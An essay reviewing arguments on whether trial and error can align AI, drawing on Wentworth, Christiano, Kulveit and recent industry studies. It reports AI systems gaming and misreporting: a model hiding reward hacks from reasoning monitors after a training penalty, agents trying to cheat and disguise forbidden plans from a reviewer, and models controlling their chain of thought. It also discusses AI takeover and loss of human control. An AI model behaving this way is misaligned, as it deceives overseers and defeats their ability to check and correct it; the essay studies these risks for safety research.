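A test can warn developers only about faults it can detect. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) makes the fullest argument that trial and error can fail for this reason without any leap in AI's abilities. He thinks people can probably fix any alignment problem they can see and keep working on, so if AI kills everyone anyway, something has probably broken the loop of trial and error. He thinks several simple mechanisms are more likely to break it than a fast takeoff or deliberate deception, and some of them could do so even if progress is slow and the AI isn't clever.

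### Training that hides faults

Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays programmers for every change that reduces the error messages on a dashboard and fines them for every change that adds more. The programmers soon write software that fails without reporting an error. The dashboard shows fewer errors, but customers have as much trouble as before, and will probably have more over time because nobody hears about new faults.

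He thinks AI developers make the same mistake with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more common. Raters can reward only what they notice, so a model that makes a mistake where they won't look scores as well as one that has stopped making it, and training encourages both. In one experiment, a network far too simple to plan a deception was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hold a hand in front of it, which looked like grasping to the people watching.

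Wentworth therefore expects a company building AGI to see some warning signs, train the model until they disappear, and leave the cause in place. He considers the objection that organisations have always hidden their problems and humanity is still here. He replies that no organisation with twentieth-century abilities could easily have wiped out the species. People often learned of a hidden fault through a disaster that humanity survived. Hidden faults are thus most dangerous on the first critical try, when nobody would survive a disaster to learn from it.

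### Not knowing what to ask

Even an honest and obedient AI could leave people ignorant of a danger. Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The generator works as promised, and he shares the plans online. He never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. The model would have said yes, but testing the generator as a source of electricity would not have revealed the danger. Eventually somebody works out how to do it, and then anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

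People might ask an AI which questions they should be asking. To show why this could fail, Wentworth describes a medieval lord who watches an enemy's technologist run water through a heap of dung and mix the result with coal and brimstone. One AI adviser tells him that the powder will explode. Another tells him that the ceremony lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge between them. To test their claims, he would have to mix explosives in his own yard on the instructions of an adviser he has no reason to trust. In the comments on the essay, Wentworth adds that acting on malicious advice even once could permanently break the loop of trial and error.

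Part of the lord's trouble is that he meets gunpowder in its finished form. If he had spent years watching powders that fizzed, then powders that flared, then one that burst a pot, he would have had a good idea of what to test. Small steps help when a weaker version of the danger comes first. They would help less with the generator, because earlier designs might have been no easier to turn into bombs than an ordinary power station.

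A similar but much milder case involved Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that this model is very good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before answering. The ability matters because developers read that reasoning for signs of misconduct. Nobody knew about it when Google released the model, because the test that measures it did not exist yet. In October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored higher than every newer model. Since the ability did not follow the general upward trend, a forecaster who relied on that trend would have missed it.

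Some harms escape testing because they are slow. Petrol companies added lead to their fuel because it made engines run more smoothly. People already knew that lead was poisonous, but finding out what a little of it in the air would do to a whole population would have required a huge test lasting decades. The use of leaded petrol in effect became that test, with everyone as a subject. Wentworth accepts that a technology that killed people would attract attention sooner. He suggests that AI might instead make people more foolish or more aggressive over many years, until they could no longer deal with some other danger, though he doesn't present this as likely.

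The pace of AI progress matters most when harm is slow to appear. If a harm took twenty years to become visible, AI's time horizon would by then have doubled about thirty-four times at METR's original rate, or about sixty-seven times at its latest rate.

### Goals that nobody can measure

Wentworth's last mechanism comes from Paul Christiano, whom he quotes. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't help someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no result soon afterwards will show whether the help was good. Similarly, it is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to improve their lives.

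An easy measure can be a good guide until something pursues it so hard that it no longer reflects the real goal. A police force might lower the crime figures by catching burglars, but a more ingenious one could also discourage people from reporting burglaries. Christiano expects people to keep fixing their measures until the world AI manages becomes too complicated for them to follow. He thinks people could gradually lose control as a result.

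Wentworth considers this the most fundamental difficulty. In most fields engineers know what they want, whereas in alignment, working out what people want is a large part of the problem. One commenter doubts that a precise, formal definition of human values would avoid the difficulty. People would still rely on trial and error, because they would make mistakes in the definition, discover some of them by seeing what a real system did, and revise it. A clever enough system could satisfy the definition in an unintended way and hide that it had done so.

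All of this could happen without a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Better AI would find larger gaps between a measure and the goal it is meant to track, but the increase could be gradual.

### Whether partial success is worth having

The commenter who objected that *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* treats the loop as either working or failing then argued with Wentworth about RLHF. RLHF hides some faults but fixes others, so the commenter thought it could make the loop work better, though whether it helps enough is an open question.

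Wentworth answered that companies will use methods like RLHF anyway, so extra work on them by alignment researchers would matter only if ordinary commercial effort fell just short of what was needed. He thought that would be a strange coincidence, since people are generally "unlikely to hit/miss by a little bit". The commenter replied that early research could make the difference, for example by finding particular failures in time for people to develop better methods.

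Wentworth's rule is sensible if the extra research adds only a little to what companies do for their own reasons. But he also puts the chance that trial and error will fail to align AGI close to 100%, and the rule doesn't support that figure. He bases it mainly on his examples and on Christiano, who, as the commenter noted, thinks the measurement problem is much less likely to be fatal. The examples show that errors can stay hidden, but not how often they will when many people are looking for them.

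### Harms's one chance in nine

Harms took up that question in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a reply to Wentworth's criticism of an earlier proposal. Harms asks whether people could start with an AI that is roughly corrigible (willing to accept correction and shutdown) and carefully improve it until it is fully so. Harms agrees with Wentworth that this would be reckless and would probably fail, but they disagree about whether anyone can know in advance that it will.

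The essay's test case is Yunna, an AI from a novel by Harms. Thousands of copies of Yunna can work together, and Harms compares them to a thousand very fast people with an IQ of 150. Conditions are about as favourable as they could be. People can read Yunna's reasoning, specialists study what happens inside the network, security is excellent, and the person in charge is wise and cautious. Yunna has also trained on many examples of accepting shutdown and of reporting other copies that propose a plot.

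Harms goes through Wentworth's mechanisms one at a time. Yunna might suddenly get smarter, perhaps because one copy finds a useful idea and shares it with the rest, but watchful people could notice and turn the system off. Yunna might also come to prefer *looking* corrigible, and gently steer people towards its own mistaken idea of corrigibility. Harms suggests countering this by having other programs reword Yunna's arguments, to remove anything that persuades by style alone, before a council of sceptical philosophers and researchers reads them.

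Harms then guesses at the odds. A jump in ability has a 25% chance of causing disaster, deception and hidden problems have a 50% chance, and confusion about what to aim for has a 70% chance. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is:

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%

These are rough guesses, which Harms calls thinking out loud, but we can use them to estimate how much depends on a jump. If AI progress were certain to be continuous, the first factor would become 1 and the chance of success would rise only to 15%. If people could reliably detect deception and hidden problems instead, it would rise to about 22%, and if they also knew exactly what to aim for, to 75%. The calculation ignores the possibility that gradual progress would also make the other two dangers somewhat smaller. Even so, someone who shares Harms's guesses should care much more about hidden errors than about jumps.

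Harms expects a roughly corrigible AI to search its own mind for bad intentions. Wentworth's main reply is that training rewards what a model produces and cannot directly reward how it thinks. Wentworth therefore thinks the AI would more easily learn to write convincing reports of such searches than to carry them out. People and today's models both settle on an answer and then make up an account of how they reached it.

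Harms compares the situation to teaching algebra. A right answer doesn't prove that a student understands, since the student might be cheating or reading the teacher's face. But the teacher can check for devices, set harder questions, leave the room and ask for an essay on the principles, and each success is some evidence of understanding. Wentworth thinks this kind of reasoning rarely works in practice. He says people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are related, and would do better to ignore the easy measure. Harms suggests that many fields make progress despite similar problems, but Wentworth mostly disagrees. He says the fields that progress have some other source of correction, such as customers who can recognise a bad product, and the rest stagnate or fake their results.

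His advice to ignore indirect evidence goes too far, because people can sometimes check one indirect measure against another, as Google did by accident in 2026.

### Google's accidental penalty

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for reward hacking mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well as to its answers. Google later analysed the penalty's effects using a small run that was not part of any released model, and published the results in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

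During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Anyone who counted only the words would have thought the penalty was a success.

The figures can be combined if the number of shortcuts rose in line with the features that indicate them. The table sets the starting number of shortcuts to 100.

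| | Start of the run | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent shortcuts | 11 | 46 |

On that assumption, shortcuts the model didn't mention became about four times as common, while those it mentioned openly fell by only a tenth. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, but it used far fewer of the telltale words when it did.

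This closely resembles the software executive's dashboard. It happened in a small model during a single run, with no leap in ability and no sign that the model was planning anything. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a related result in openly available models. The researchers added a common penalty meant to keep a model close to its original behaviour, not to discourage cheating. The models still learned to hack their tasks, but their written reasoning described honest attempts to solve them.

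Google's case also gives optimists some encouragement. Google could tell that something was wrong because it also measured features of the solutions themselves, which the penalty did not directly affect. It could identify the cause because, in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate throughout. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google did eventually learn by trial and error, but what it learned was about the training method, and it did so only because someone compared two measures.

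The episode is a reason to be careful with encouraging statistics. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That may well be real progress, but detected cheating would fall whether developers had fixed the fault or hidden it. To tell which has happened, they need a check that played no part in training. Such checks may become scarcer, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

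### Faults with a score

When people do have several good measures, AI can now do much of the trial and error itself. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) describes an experiment that Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. It covered ten known faults, including deception, flattery and giving in to requests for harmful help. For each fault, five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the existing research, proposing ways to retrain a small model and testing them. Each attempt took about half an hour of training on one chip.

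Several precautions made it hard for the agents to hide a fault instead of fixing it. They had to improve results on three to five different tests, and they scored zero if any one result failed to improve. The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept a further test entirely secret. The researchers also had another AI talk to each retrained model to try to provoke the fault.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on the secret test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. That comparison favors the agents, because they made about 150 attempts at each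 fault, while the people could not revise their proposals.

These results count against Wentworth's view that training mainly hides problems. If the models had only learned to look good on the tests they trained for, they should have done badly on one they had not trained for. But Chen and colleagues also found support for Wentworth. When the agents worked towards a single test, they improved on that test but the gains did not carry over to others. The models improved more broadly only when they trained against several tests.

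The researchers designed the study carefully and rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could not reliably detect a loss of less than about 11 to 13 points. The models' scores for following instructions fell on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on half of them, and every one of those methods passed the check.

A monitor that read the agents' reasoning found that they too had tried to cheat, in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). Most of these agents had rerun the same method hoping for a lucky score, but eight had tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans, for instance by disguising a forbidden one. None of the cheating affected the final results. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal misconduct in its reasoning. A penalty like Google's could end that tendency.

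Another trial bears on MacAskill's hope that each AI system can help to align the next. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about sixty hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The step between the two models was small, as optimists recommend. However, Sonnet was working to improve scores on the same kind of audit that was used to measure its success, so the result is less impressive than those from the secret tests.

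### Research without a score

The agents could succeed because somebody had already identified each fault and built tests for it. Without a test, Chen and colleagues write, automated researchers have "nothing to hill-climb against". They say a test might not exist because the fault may have appeared only in the newest models, or because it may have been too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother measuring it. The second possibility makes gradual progress less reassuring, because people could study a slowly growing fault early but have little reason to while it is small.

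Somebody must then decide which unmeasured problems deserve attention, and AI is much worse at that. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from bad ones. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from one to five. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, and for each pair the researchers were confident and the two scores differed by at least two points.

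The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about ten points either way, so it may have done little better than chance. The results of almost all the other models were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing, including those of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best available at general work as agents. Models that were better at measurable tasks had not become better at judging research as a result.

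People did better, but by less than one might hope. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with 77% of the final answers. Agreement was only 53% before the discussions and filtering. The answers record which proposals researchers preferred, since nobody carried out the research to see which were better.

Wentworth points out that people who don't understand a subject usually consult an expert, but need some expertise to choose a good one. His example is managers who know nothing about software and can't tell good engineers from bad. In alignment, even the experts often disagree about whose judgement to trust, and customers can't settle the disagreement by switching providers.

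A commenter on *TASTE* thinks the experiment underrates how well both people and Fable 5 can judge proposals. The commenter estimates that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 did very little reasoning and could not search the web. Baig and colleagues expect future models to close the gap.

### More time or better tests

Slower progress would give developers more rounds of trial and error, but a round helps only if people notice the problem. Extra rounds can quickly stop helping. Suppose a model has 100 faults, and its developer's tests can detect 80 of them. In each round, the developer addresses half of the faults that the tests still detect. Nine in ten of these are fixed, but training only hides the rest.

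| Rounds | Faults the tests detect | Hidden faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 24 | 64 |
| 4 | 5 | 27.5 | 32.5 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 28 | 28.3 |
| 60 | 0 | 28 | 28 |

The first four rounds remove two-thirds of the faults, so a jump that prevented those rounds would do a lot of damage. The next fifty-six rounds remove fewer than five faults. By the eighth round the tests find almost nothing wrong, although more than a quarter of the faults remain. If the tests could detect 90 of the original faults instead of 80, four rounds would leave about 24 faults, fewer than remain after sixty rounds with the weaker tests.

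Real developers would not use the same tests sixty times, and much of the value of extra time is that they could build better ones. The test that revealed Gemini 3.1 Pro's control over its reasoning came after the model. With slower progress, more such tests would exist before the models for which they mattered most. Extra time also helps directly with harms that develop slowly, including faults that appear only after a model has worked for days or weeks.

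Small steps also make it more likely that what people learn about hidden faults in one model will be true of the next. Google DeepMind's safety team relies on this in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026). The team thinks current models are probably similar enough to the ones that will greatly accelerate AI research that progress on aligning current models will carry over. It has therefore shifted towards work on the Gemini models that Google is building now.

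But more time doesn't by itself produce better tests. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. A developer can find out within minutes whether a program runs, but may need many long trials to observe a rare fault even once. If AI speeds up work that can be scored quickly and reliably, it will widen the gap between what models can do and what people know about them, whatever the overall pace of progress. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes to counter this by having automated researchers work on evaluation methods, such as ways to detect scheming or to supervise work that people can't easily judge. Researchers can measure some of that work, for example by planting a fault in a model and checking whether a new method finds it.

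More time and better tests would do little about goals that nobody knows how to measure. Someone who plants a fault knows the right answer, but nobody has a right answer to compare with an AI's advice to Bob about how he should vote. People could take such advice from steadily improving systems for many years without learning whether it was good.

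## When errors are seen and not corrected

Developers find more faults with better tests, but somebody still has to fix them. Several pessimists expect trial and error to fail at that stage. In their view, AI could improve smoothly and people could see what was going wrong, yet nobody would be both able and willing to fix it.

### Steam engines and accidents

Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has suggested that if developers only need to train away bad behaviour that is easy to detect, aligning AI is at most about as hard as building the steam engine. He expects them to succeed in that case. MichaelDickens (2026), in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, replies that people would probably die even if alignment were that easy. Inventors had been making steam pumps for decades before Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769.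 Cugnot left out brakes, which pumps had not needed, and allegedly drove into a wall, but later inventors could learn from his crash.

Dickens describes two ways a similar mistake with superintelligence could be fatal. A developer might overlook something just as simple and get no chance to add it, which is the first-try argument again. Or a developer might know how to align the system but skip the work for fear that a competitor will build superintelligence first. Better tests would not help in the second case, because the developer already knows what to do.

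A commenter reasonably thought the steam-engine comparison might refer only to the total effort that alignment needs. But a problem that takes little effort to solve can still cause many accidents before it is solved, as happened with steamboats.

Steamboat engine explosions had killed more than two thousand Americans by 1838, according to Routledge's *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*. Alabama required inspections from 1826 and other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because they covered only travel within each state.

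The fullest figures come from a study of boats on the western rivers, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), which also describes how slowly knowledge spread. Between 1831 and 1836, researchers at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories about the explosions. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and boatmen went on arguing about the causes. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents printed 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the old one.

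Congress passed its first safety law in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people. The law required inspections without saying what inspectors should check, and boat owners paid the inspectors' fees. Langlois and colleagues found no effect on safety. A second law, in 1852, required a yearly pressure test and let inspectors license engineers. In 1853, the number of explosions per mile was less than a quarter of what the earlier trend predicted. Congress had improved on its first attempt, contrary to Yudkowsky's law of continued failure, but the second law came 28 years after a fatal explosion in New York first led to a bill.

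Langlois and colleagues also find that boats became safer per mile almost from the start, before the government stepped in, as builders adopted better pumps and gauges. The table groups their yearly figures, leaving out 1830 because its mileage estimate appears to repeat the one for 1828. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Average deaths a year |
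|---|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 38 | 18 |
| 1831–1838 | 21 | 92 |
| 1839–1852 | 9 | 111 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 72 |

Steamboat explosions per mile fell by three-quarters before the 1852 law, but yearly deaths rose sixfold because people travelled so much more. The same could happen with AI. If a developer halved its models' failure rate every year while their use tripled, the number of failures would grow by half each year.

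For a danger that people can't recover from, the total number of failures matters more than the rate. The years in the table include 278 steamboat explosions. If each had carried a 1% chance of an irreversible disaster, the chance of avoiding one would have been 0.99²⁷⁸, or about 6%. The explosions carried no such risk, so people could learn from them slowly.

### Why institutions look after people

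Passengers and voters could at least put pressure on shipowners and Congress. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that AI could slowly remove such pressure, even without a jump in ability or any AI system plotting against people.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work, so whoever runs them has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because they have never seen it missing.

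Wages link what companies make to what people want. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved to harder ones. AI might do the harder ones too. A company that kept its human staff would then lose business to one that replaced them. Consumers' share of spending would shrink along with wages, and companies would increasingly produce for other buyers, including businesses run by AI. People might still be richer than today while having little influence over what the economy produced. In the worst case, those businesses would outbid people for land and energy.

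Governments depend on people for taxes, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that are funded by oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. Police and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated forces might obey the order, and AI surveillance could help a government stop protests before they grew.

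Culture has depended on people to spread ideas, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates, harmful ideas could flourish whether or not any humans survive. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, singles this out as a great point. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example. Users posted so many conversations with Sydney, the badly behaved personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, that the conversations entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models can now easily imitate Sydney.

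A healthy institution might not reliably correct an unhealthy one. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that had grown rich from automation could also spend money on lobbying and advertising to prevent the correction.

In this account, people may see every step. Official statistics would record the fall in labour's share of income, and each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked. But any company or country that holds back puts itself at a disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions and limiting what AI systems may own, but they expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps that companies will try to get around and some countries will not adopt. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

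Their evidence is mostly historical analogy. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, their co-author David Duvenaud compared humanity to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and could see the Industrial Revolution happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings went from absolute rulers to figureheads. These cases show that a powerful group can watch its own decline without stopping it. But in both cases power passed to other people, and neither group lost the means to live.

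The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive even when the state loses some of the dependence on its citizens that helped create them. Norwegians still work and pay taxes, though, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if nearly all human work lost its value.

### Going out with a whimper

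Christiano described a similar decline, which he calls "going out with a whimper", in *What failure looks like* (2019). Wentworth took from this essay the problem of goals that nobody can measure. Christiano expects that once the world becomes too complicated for people to correct the measures AI pursues, the AI systems themselves will resist any large reform.

Many people would sense that something was wrong, and popular movements might push for reform, but he expects them to be badly aimed. Experts would disagree because people really would be getting richer for a while. A country that slowed down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

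In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano compared delegating work to AI with hiring 100 billion employees. He argued that eventually nobody could reverse the decision, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI systems, would oppose the reversal.

Christiano's scenario depends on AI systems pursuing the wrong goals, while Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every system followed its instructions. So solving alignment would prevent most of what Christiano describes, but it would not give anyone a reason to employ people.

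Christiano also describes a more violent ending, in which many AI systems turn on people at once during a crisis. He adds that people may not pay for expensive precautions until they have had a clear warning, but if they are good at fixing small failures, they may never have the medium-sized one that would provide it. Trial and error could therefore work well on everyday faults and leave people less willing to deal with the large one.

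### Whether one group could pull ahead

In these stories, everyone is caught in a competition that nobody wins outright. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who now heads the AI Futures Project, argued in 2019 that a single company or country might win even if takeoff was gradual. Everyone else would then be unable to correct the winner's mistakes. He later took back the main argument, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage).

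He had reasoned that during the Industrial Revolution, a country with technology thirty years ahead of the rest of the world could probably have conquered it. If AI makes progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of three years to about four months should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common, and he assumed that a company could keep one as progress sped up.

That assumption was the mistake. Suppose the world discovers 30 useful ideas a year, and one company has 90 secret ones. Its rivals need three years to catch up. If the world starts discovering 300 ideas a year, they need less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the company now needs 900 secret ideas. It will discover more than before, but if nine-tenths of the ideas it uses come from public research, its rivals speed up almost as much as it does. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such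 a takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the twentieth century.

Kokotajlo still thinks one group could win. He guesses that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead. With the help of AI, it might gain control of a government through lobbying and persuasion, so it would not have to fight one. A commenter added that spying and leaks might not speed up as much as research, which would make secrets easier to keep. Kokotajlo agreed that this matters but wasn't sure that it outweighs his correction.

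All of this rests on rough historical guesses. By Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which would be enough for a decisive advantage only if progress became about a hundred times faster. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes the researcher Garriga-Alonso, who expects no new model to bring such an advantage, because models are so expensive, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far improved very smoothly. He concludes that people can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure. His argument is a good answer to the fear that one model will pull far ahead, but it doesn't answer Kulveit and colleagues, whose account doesn't depend on any model doing so.

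### A smooth takeoff and the decades after it

In a 2025 essay, *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, Raemon grants nearly all of the optimists' assumptions: takeoff is smooth, experiments on weaker AI are informative, the first superintelligent systems are fairly kind, and people use AI to build strong defences. But Raemon also assumes that nobody fully solves alignment and that no single authority is in charge. Under these conditions, Raemon guesses that most biological humans would still die out, or have to give up their humanity, within ten to eighty years, and that eighty is unrealistically long.

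The reason is natural selection. Digital minds are easy to copy and alter. If even a few of them try to take as many resources as they can, their descendants will inherit that tendency and end up with more than other minds. There may be enough for all at first, but the solar system's untapped resources will eventually run out. Minds that protect slower, weaker beings such as humans would then be at a disadvantage.

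Raemon illustrates the temptation with *Factorio*, a video game about a stranded traveller who builds factories to get home. Raemon tried not to harm the planet's native creatures, but the only oil in sight was under one of their colonies. Finding another oil field took a long time, and destroying the colony would have been easy.

The kinder AI systems might see this coming and agree to prevent it. Raemon accepts that this would solve the problem, but only if they acted while still dominant. They would think so much faster than people that a year's delay could be equivalent to centuries of evolution.

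Raemon admits uncertainty, and the argument has an obvious gap, since a few greedy minds can take over only if the rest let them grow, and a majority with far more resources could stop them early. One commenter doubts that anybody could plan for this. Someone who saw the first steam engines in 1712 might have imagined steam-powered ships and trains, but could not have foreseen everything that followed. The commenter prefers to deal with problems as they arise, but admits that this may not end well either.

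### Competition, law and resistance

Competition can also correct mistakes. A commenter on Wentworth's essay about iterative design points out that badly run organisations usually fail long before they can endanger everyone else. Companies lose customers, governments lose elections, people move away, as East Germans did in 1989, and the law deals with some of the worst cases. The people in these organisations survive and join better ones.

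This is a good description of how societies have learned from failure, but it depends on people having money or labour they can withhold. A company fears losing customers who have money, and a government fears losing citizens who work and pay taxes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would weaken both threats. Competition would still remove organisations, but they might be the ones that kept employing people.

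*Why do we need social singularity?*, by the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), is the most detailed published criticism of the paper. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, assume that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, and treat people as onlookers. But English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The workers whom AI threatens are often highly skilled, so they may organise better than the machine-breakers did. Jedlička also expects the European Union, with its stronger protection for workers, to follow a different path from the United States or China.

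He suggests that fear of powerful AI could cause a political upheaval before such AI exists, which might slow or stop its development. In that case, predicting disempowerment would help prevent it.

Jedlička is right that the paper says little about conflict, but it does argue that strikes and protests lose their force as employers and governments need people less. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. A strike works while the strikers are hard to replace, so people would have to resist before AI could do most of their jobs.

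His historical evidence is no stronger than theirs. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and he concedes that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power and that nothing guarantees a correction this time. In the United States in 2026, concern among the public and within AI companies helped put the pacing proposals on the agenda but had produced no new laws by early December.

Other readers accept that people could lose influence but expect it to pass to a small group of humans, or to AI systems that are misaligned in the ordinary sense. If AI systems were aligned and wise, they could warn their users about what was happening. One reply is that a law-abiding AI might refuse to help anyone challenge a government that had stopped responding to its citizens.

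### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most optimistic answer, which is that all of this will be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects AI to transform society over decades and thinks people are on track to deal with catastrophic risks, though they have work to do. According to the review site Jotwell, he and Kapoor separate three stages. A better language model is an invention, a legal research tool that uses it is an innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Diffusion is usually slow, so people could have years to notice and correct problems even if laboratory progress is rapid.

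Radiology supports them. Around 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, but Prospect magazine reports that it has also hired 55% more radiologists since Hinton's remark. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.

This evidence comes from one hospital, and its large number of models suggests that each does a narrow job. An AI that could do nearly all of a radiologist's work might spread differently. The rapid rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index weakens the argument that AI can only help with parts of a job, though it doesn't show that clients are replacing freelancers.

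Slow adoption also doesn't settle where adoption leads. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* points out that gradual progress over several decades could still end with AI that can replace people in most of their work. When machines replaced physical labor, people moved to mental work, and it isn't clear what they would turn to if AI replaced that too. Kulveit and colleagues' argument applies as well over forty years as over four, unless people use the extra time to change the incentives.

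Narayanan advises policymakers to make society more resilient and to promote the spread of AI. Faster adoption would reveal failures sooner and give more people practice handling them, but according to Kulveit and colleagues, it would also speed up the loss of human influence.

Labour's share of American income has stayed near 60% for over a century, so changes in it could eventually show who is right. Wages would be a poor guide, because they could rise for years before falling. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because people become more productive at the rest, and then collapse before automation is complete. Workers would therefore have little reason to demand changes while their wages were rising, even though that is when they would have the most power to do so.
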